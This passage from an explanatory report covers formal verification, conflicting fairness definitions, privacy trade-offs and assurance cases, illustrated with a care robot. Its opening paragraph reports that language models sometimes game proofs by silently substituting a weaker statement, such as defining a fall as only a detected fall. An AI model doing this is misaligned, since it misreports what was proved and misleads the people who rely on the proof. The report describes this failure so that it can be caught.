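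AI can also make a proof easier by changing what it proves. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) describes models that replace a mathematical statement with a simpler one without showing that the two are equivalent. Suppose a model has to prove that a care robot calls for help within four minutes of every fall. It could define a "fall" as an event that the detector has reported, and then produce a valid proof that doesn't cover the falls the detector missed. Comparing the proved statement with an approved original can catch this, but only if someone has written the original and checked its definitions.

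Moving the burden to specifications is still an improvement for ordinary software. A person can read a one-page rule about who may unlock the front door, but not a million lines of proof. Keles welcomes proofs about machine code, such as those by Anthropic and Theorem, because they leave people with less to trust, but he thinks the amount left to trust is still huge.

Making proofs easier to produce helps less with learned components, because it doesn't define a pedestrian or reduce the number of cases in a large transformer. It helps most with the software around the network, such as the monitor, the fallback and the access policy. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions, and part of her programme develops ways for people to write and examine them. An open question for the programme is to what extent AI models will remain steerable enough to help with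 this work until 2030.

Proofs that are easy to produce can also help find mistakes in specifications. Claude found many of CLEVER's errors while trying to prove its own specification equivalent to the human one. A team could look for such mistakes by having two people write the same rule separately and asking an AI model to prove that the versions agree. If it can't, the counterexample shows where they differ. For ALMI, this would have revealed the mismatch between the three-minute and four-minute bans on calling after a refusal. The stakeholders would still have to decide how long the robot should wait.

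## Handling conflicts between properties and writing the assurance case

A team can write good specifications and prove every one of them, yet still face a hard choice because some properties conflict. Simple arithmetic rules out certain combinations of fairness properties.

### Two definitions of fairness

Suppose a care service uses a program to predict which clients will fall in the next year, and puts a camera in the bedroom of everyone the program flags. The service has 1,000 clients in the north of a city, where 50% fall during the year, and 1,000 in the south, where 20% do.

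The program seems to treat the two districts alike. Its precision is 80% in both, meaning that 80% of the clients it flags do fall. Its miss rate is also the same, because it fails to flag 20% of the clients who fall. The other numbers follow from these:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who fall | 500 | 200 |
| Clients who fall and get a camera | 400 | 160 |
| All clients who get a camera | 500 | 200 |
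| Clients who get a camera but don't fall | 100 | 40 |
| All clients who don't fall | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of clients who don't fall but get a camera. Among clients who don't fall, northern clients are four times as likely as southern clients to have an unnecessary camera in their bedroom.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. If p is the base rate, which here is the share of a group who fall, then

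false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

For the north this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for the south it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs. Two groups with different base rates can't have the same precision, miss rate and false-positive rate unless the program makes no false alarms.

Chouldechova calls equal precision "predictive parity", and equal false-positive and miss rates "error rate balance". Moving from one to the other has drawbacks. To cut the north's false-positive rate to 5% and keep its precision at 80%, the program would have to miss 80% of the northern clients who fall. Raising the south's false-positive rate to 20% instead would mean installing another 120 unnecessary cameras there, and precision would drop to 50%.

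This conflict was behind the public argument over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the label was equally precise for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones, which widened the gap.

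A service could give up only part of error rate balance. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that equal precision and equal miss rates are compatible, as in the example, but advises practitioners to consider the difference in false-positive rates before aiming for both.

Equal false-positive rates don't always mean fair treatment either. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns against using this rate to judge how well a group fares, since it depends on who else is in the group. If the northern district enrolled another 500 healthy people who never fall and whom the program never flags, its false-positive rate would drop from 20% to 10%, but the same 100 people would still have cameras they didn't need. Making predictions worse can sometimes lower a group's rate too.

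A verifier could prove that a program meets either definition for a stated population, but the proof wouldn't show which definition the service should use. The choice depends partly on what happens to the people the program flags. If they get a camera, the service has good reason to worry about false positives. If they get free physiotherapy, a missed client has a stronger complaint than one who gets a few unnecessary sessions.

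### Proving fairness between individuals

Individual fairness concerns pairs of people instead of group averages, as in the earlier example of two loan applicants who differ only in gender. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes checking individual fairness for one sample from checking it for a whole domain of inputs. For a whole domain, tools either calculate ranges for the network's outputs or give the problem to an SMT solver, as robustness verifiers do.

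Suppose the fall program calculates a score a + 0.1s, where a is a client's frailty between 0 and 1, and s is 1 for women and 0 for men. It flags anyone with a score above 0.5. A woman with a frailty of 0.45 gets a camera, and a man with the same frailty doesn't. A check around a frailty of 0.8 would find nothing wrong, because the program flags both. Testing twenty random pairs would miss the problem about 12% of the time, since the decisions differ for only a tenth of the frailty range, while a verifier that covers the whole range would be certain to find it.

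Larger networks make this harder because the tool has to follow two runs at once. A network with 300 ReLU units, the number in one ACAS Xu network, becomes a problem with 600. The two runs share most of their inputs, which helps, but the tool has to track that connection through every layer.

Verification also doesn't make an unfair network fairer. *Correct-By-Construction* therefore aims to certify fairness through training, and *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers repairing networks. In the small example, the repair is to delete s from the formula. The program would then treat equally frail men and women alike. But if women are frailer on average, it would still flag more of them, and a proof of individual fairness can't settle whether that difference between the groups is fair.

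### When one property weakens another

Privacy and fairness can conflict because the noise added to protect privacy distorts small counts more than large ones. Suppose the care service publishes the number of falls in each group with differential privacy, using Laplace noise and an ε of 0.1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14, which is 1.4% of a count of 1,000 but about 70% of a count of 20. The service could plan well for most of its clients while knowing very little about what a small minority needs.

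Private training may have a similar effect, because it limits what a model can learn from any one example. If only 30 of the recordings show wheelchair users, the detector may learn less about their falls than about everyone else's.

Training for robustness also usually lowers accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition, and an average can hide which users are most affected. Suppose robust training lowers a detector's average accuracy from 95% to 93%. If accuracy falls only one point, to 94%, for 90% of users, it must fall to 84% for the other 10%. A developer who reports only the averages would miss this, so she should measure accuracy for each group before and after changing the training.

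To do that, she needs to know who belongs to each group, but users may prefer not to tell a robot manufacturer about their ethnicity or disabilities. She could ask volunteers to provide the information only for the audit. If she also publishes the results with differential privacy, each published error rate uses up part of the privacy budget.

These conflicts require somebody to decide how much of one property to give up for another, even when every proof is correct. An assurance case can record that decision and the reasons for it.

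### What an assurance case contains

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to its supporting evidence and assumptions. A safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, starts from a top claim such as "this robot is acceptably safe in the homes of people who live alone". The team breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and explains why the smaller claims together support the larger one.

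The case should also record doubts and the answers to them. Safety engineers call these doubts "defeaters", though in SLEEC rules the word means an exception. A doubt about the fall detector might concern the claim itself ("it missed Mrs Lee's fall on Tuesday"), the evidence ("the testers fell onto mats") or the reasoning ("a detector that works in trial homes may not work in darker ones").

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale reactor fire. Offshore oil and the railways adopted them after major accidents in the 1980s, and high-rise housing did so after the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people. A regulator sets goals, and the company has to show how it meets them. This suits technologies that change faster than detailed rules can, but it gives the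 company a good deal of control over the argument.

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The notation uses different symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and context, so a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence and see which claims have none.

### The York ethics argument

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. The top claim of its template, PRAISE, is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and context. The paper defines "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. An objection counts only if it is reasonable for people who treat one another's interests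 as equally important.

The claim rests on four principles from medical ethics, with transparency in a supporting role. Porter and colleagues illustrate them with an imagined robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station.

**Benefit.** The team lists who gains from the service, what they gain, how likely the gain is and how much it matters to them. Passengers may travel more cheaply, and residents may breathe cleaner air. The team needs evidence for these benefits and has to keep measuring them after launch, so that nobody accepts a risk in return for a benefit that doesn't occur.

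**Harm.** The team does the same for risks, including collisions, invasion of privacy, discrimination and lost work. Porter and colleagues leave open how to measure many of the non-physical harms and how much of each to tolerate.

**Autonomy.** The taxi should not manipulate or mislead people, and the people it affects should be able to consent or opt out. Where individual consent isn't practical, a trustworthy regulator may have to consent for them. The taxi should respond to reasons its passengers would endorse. For example, a woman travelling alone at night might not want it to pick up a drunken stag party, even if that would be efficient. People also need a way to stop or avoid a taxi that malfunctions.

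The first three parts each produce a table of who gets what, and the team compares these tables in the justice argument. This argument rules out certain combinations, such as a group bearing risk and getting nothing in return. Pedestrians must therefore gain something from the taxis, and drivers who lose their jobs need meaningful compensation. If the team can't remove such a combination, Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that it should not deploy the system. The team then checks whether the service entrenches existing inequalities, for instance because disabled passengers can't use it.

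Finally, specialists and the people affected discuss the remaining trade-offs, moving between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts until they can all endorse the result. They might agree on condition that the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service if the air gets worse.

**Transparency** requires giving people enough accurate and relevant information, in a form they can understand, to judge the other four parts. This information covers how the system reaches its outputs and how its developers made their decisions.

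The template can help with the choice that the fairness verifier left open. A northern client could complain that the service is four times as likely to film her unnecessarily as it is to film a southern client unnecessarily. The service could reply that it also catches 400 falls in the north and only 160 in the south. She might accept that, or point out that a pressure mat by the bed would catch many of the same falls without filming anyone. If she is right, she can reasonably reject the camera under either definition of fairness.

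Porter and colleagues reply to Munn, who calls ethical principles meaningless, isolated from engineering and toothless. They answer that they define their terms, allow for trade-offs, and expect ethical frameworks to play a growing part in regulation. The first two replies are good. The third depends on what regulators do, because a company that writes a PRAISE case voluntarily can also choose the panel and ignore its conclusion. The robo-taxi example is hypothetical, so it can't show whether real passengers, drivers and executives would reach agreement.

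### The BIG argument

In 2025 the York group made PRAISE the top layer of BIG, a larger structure for AI safety cases. The name stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A case is balanced if it weighs safety against values such as fairness and autonomy, integrated if it connects the technical and social parts, and grounded if it ties claims about a model to established safety practice, such as identifying hazards.

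The ethics argument rests on an argument about the whole system, including its backups, monitors and human supervisors. That argument rests on others about the AI models inside the system. An argument about a model trained for one purpose, such as recognising pedestrians, needs evidence about the model's data, training and performance. An argument about a general-purpose model needs evidence about its dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them, often from evaluations and from testers who try to misuse it.

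Habli and colleagues use the example of a wildfire-detecting satellite to show how a hazard becomes a measurable requirement. One hazard is that emergency services miss a fire, so the system must find 95% of the active fires that the instrument captures in its area, locate each to within 200 metres and report it within three hours of its start. Another is that a false alarm sends firefighters to the wrong place, so the system may produce no more false detections than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. A developer who reports that a model is "95% accurate" can then say which hazard the figure concerns and what happens in the other 5% of cases.

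Another of their examples is a robot that helps people dress at home and can control the curtains, lighting and heating. SLEEC rules about privacy and dignity provide part of the evidence for the robot's ethics argument. A proof that the robot follows its curtain rule would support a claim about dignity, which would in turn support the claim that the robot is acceptable. The reviewer can see what else is needed to support the claim that it is acceptable.

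The structure also discourages claims about a model on its own. Habli and colleagues argue that a language model's knowledge of dangerous germs can lead to harm only if there is also a person with bad intentions and a laboratory. A case that covers only the model leaves out those conditions. However, a developer who releases a model to millions of people can't describe every setting in which it will be used, so she would have to make broad assumptions about its users and let the companies that build on the model write their own cases.

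### A short case for a care robot

The table gives a small assurance case for a robot like ALMI. All the results are illustrative, and a real case would have many more rows.

| Claim | Method | Result | Assumption | Who must accept the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The control design calls for help within four minutes of a reported fall, unless the user responds and refuses | **Proof:** a model checker compares the design with the rule | No violation in any modelled run | The finished software behaves like the design | Care provider |
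| The detector notices falls | **Test:** 300 staged falls, each independent | None missed, so at most 1% missed | Real falls look like staged ones | User and care provider |
| The detector notices falls from wheelchairs | **Test:** the 150 of those falls that involve a wheelchair | None missed, so at most 2% missed | The testers fall as real wheelchair users do | Users with wheelchairs |
| The alarm line recovers within 60 seconds | **Test:** 60 unannounced disconnections | All recovered, so at most 5% fail | Real faults resemble the staged ones | Care provider |
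| The voice assistant can't send video out of the house | **Proof:** a tool checks the access policy | The policy permits no such request | Every request goes through the policy | User and her visitors |
| The detector reveals little about anyone whose recordings trained it | **Proof:** differential privacy for all of one person's data | ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁹ | The training code adds the right noise | People in the recordings |
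| Waiting a minute after a refusal respects the user | **Human judgement:** 12 users and carers discuss the rule | Ten accept it, two want no call at all | The 12 can speak for people with greater impairments | User or her legal representative |
| The benefits and risks are fairly shared | **Human judgement:** a panel compares them group by group | Acceptable, with a review after three months | The panel has heard from everyone affected | Everyone affected, through the panel |

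Each of the three test results is a 95% upper limit, so the team can be only 85% confident that all three hold at once, unless it knows more about how their errors are related.

Comparing the rows shows where more work would help. The robot could fail to call because the detector misses up to 1% of falls or because the alarm line doesn't recover in time. If the line is down at the start of one fall in 100 and stays down too long in 5% of those cases, it blocks the call in only 0.05% of falls. A better detector would therefore prevent more harm than a stronger proof about the control design or a more reliable router.

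Suppose a nurse asks about the gap in ALMI's repaired rule, under which the robot need not call if the user refuses help and then loses consciousness. The team could address this by making the robot ask again every minute and call if she doesn't reply. The team would then have to rerun the proof with the new rule. It would also have to consult the users and carers again, because the robot would keep disturbing someone who had asked it to leave her alone.

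The last column needs as much thought as the first. In ordinary safety engineering, the organisation responsible for a risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. UK regulation generally expects risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company can stop when reducing a risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth. PRAISE adds the question of whether the person who bears the risk could reasonably object. If a second sensor costing £100 would halve the number of missed falls, the user probably could reasonably object, even if the provider was willing to miss 1% of falls.

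The people in the training recordings are easy to overlook. They bear a small privacy risk but may never own a robot, and risk without benefit is one of the combinations PRAISE rules out. The manufacturer might pay them or offer them a discount on the robot. A smaller ε would lower their risk but wouldn't give them any benefit.

### How an outsider checks the case

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), by researchers from OpenAI, universities and other organisations, considers how outsiders could check what AI developers say about themselves. It defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments. The paper uses "verify" more loosely than specialists in formal methods do, because most of the claims it considers can only be judged likely or unlikely. It compares AI with aviation, where passengers rely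 on laws, institutions and technology rather than an aircraft manufacturer's publicity.

Their ten recommendations cover institutions, software and hardware. They include a task force on how to conduct and pay for independent audits, rewards for people who find bias or safety flaws, and shared incident reports. Safety-critical systems would keep audit trails so that a regulator could trace the steps that led to a crash. Governments would fund more computing power for academics, who otherwise can't test claims about the largest models.

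An auditor of the care robot would need different methods for different rows. She can rerun a proof if the team supplies the design, the rule and the tool, and then spend most of her time on the assumption listed beside it. For a test, she should choose some new falls without telling the team and ask how many earlier trials the team left out of its report. If the team ran the 300 falls three times and reported only the run without a miss, the results would not support the 1% limit.

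She can't rerun a judgement in the same way, but she can find out who chose the 12 users and carers, what the team told them, and why two disagreed. She could also put the same question to a second group. If that group rejected the one-minute wait, neither group would have made a mistake, but the provider could no longer claim that users broadly accept the rule.

Finally, she should compare the software described in the assurance case with the software on the robot and read the incident records. If the audit trail shows 40 refused calls in a month, the robot might be respecting its users, or it might keep mistaking people sitting on the floor for people who have fallen.

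Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that being able to check claims is not enough, because some important claims can't be checked and developers still need incentives to behave well. An auditor whom the manufacturer pays and can replace has little incentive to press difficult questions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Since 2020, safety cases have spread to the most capable AI models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs.

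Feakins and colleagues criticize most of the assurance cases researchers have produced so far for concentrating on the decision to release a model and arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests confirm only part of that. They would like cases to begin before training, cover decisions about data and methods, and continue until the developer withdraws the model. They also note that frontier AI has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements. An auditor can check whether a developer met its own threshold, but has little basis for judging whether the threshold was high enough.

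### Confirmation bias

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may stop once they have found plenty of evidence that it is safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan as an example of what can happen when a team sets out only to prove its claim. Habli and colleagues say the later review highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise that does little for safety.

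Supporters of safety cases take the criticism seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers at York, reject some objections, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further, saying research has shown that producing a case without this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. In AI, Ryan Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases would harm researchers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

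One remedy is to have engineers argue that a system is unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company asks engineers to do this and record every doubt they can think of, which the team then tries to eliminate. Engineers tend to find what they are looking for, and here that tendency benefits the user. The company is enthusiastic about the results, but it is assessing its own method.

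*Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes the search for doubts part of the whole process, partly because outside reviewers tend to arrive only occasionally and late. Its methods include a "countercase", a complete argument that the top claim is false. For the care robot, someone would have to argue as strongly as possible that it endangers its user. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) consider vigorous, sceptical debate the best defence.

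A doubt is useful later only if someone records it properly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and draws up 16 criteria for recording a doubt. Its card covers who raised the doubt, what prompted it, which version of the system it concerns, how serious it is, how the team responded, which arguments the team rejected and what risk remains. If a new engineer three years later wonders why the robot asks again every minute and thinks about removing the feature, the nurse's question about a user who loses consciousness would still be on file.

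A complete set of cards can itself create false confidence. A team that has answered 19 of 20 doubts may seem nearly finished even if the remaining doubt is whether the detector works in the dark. The count also omits doubts that nobody thought of. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts doubts from six published safety arguments into seven categories, which a team could use as prompts to find missing ones. Its search often found papers that contained part of an assurance case but mentioned no doubts. *CoDefeater* uses two case studies to investigate whether language models can suggest doubts that people have missed.

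There is little evidence that any of these remedies makes systems safer. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two cases and left user studies for later. Habli and colleagues report critics' complaint that safety cases lack robust evidence of effectiveness, and accept that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. The practitioners in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found assurance cases helpful for communicating across disciplines and managing safety issues, but complained of poor tools, poor fit with their other work and too few experienced people. Their answers are good evidence that assurance cases help colleagues communicate, which may prevent some accidents, but they don't measure how many faults the method finds.

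Researchers could measure that directly by planting ten faults in the care robot's assurance case, such as a test that reused the same fall or a proof about an old version of the software. Half the reviewers would get the case in its usual form, and the other half would have to argue that the robot was unsafe. If the first group found four faults and the second found seven, a care provider would have a much better reason to pay for the extra work.
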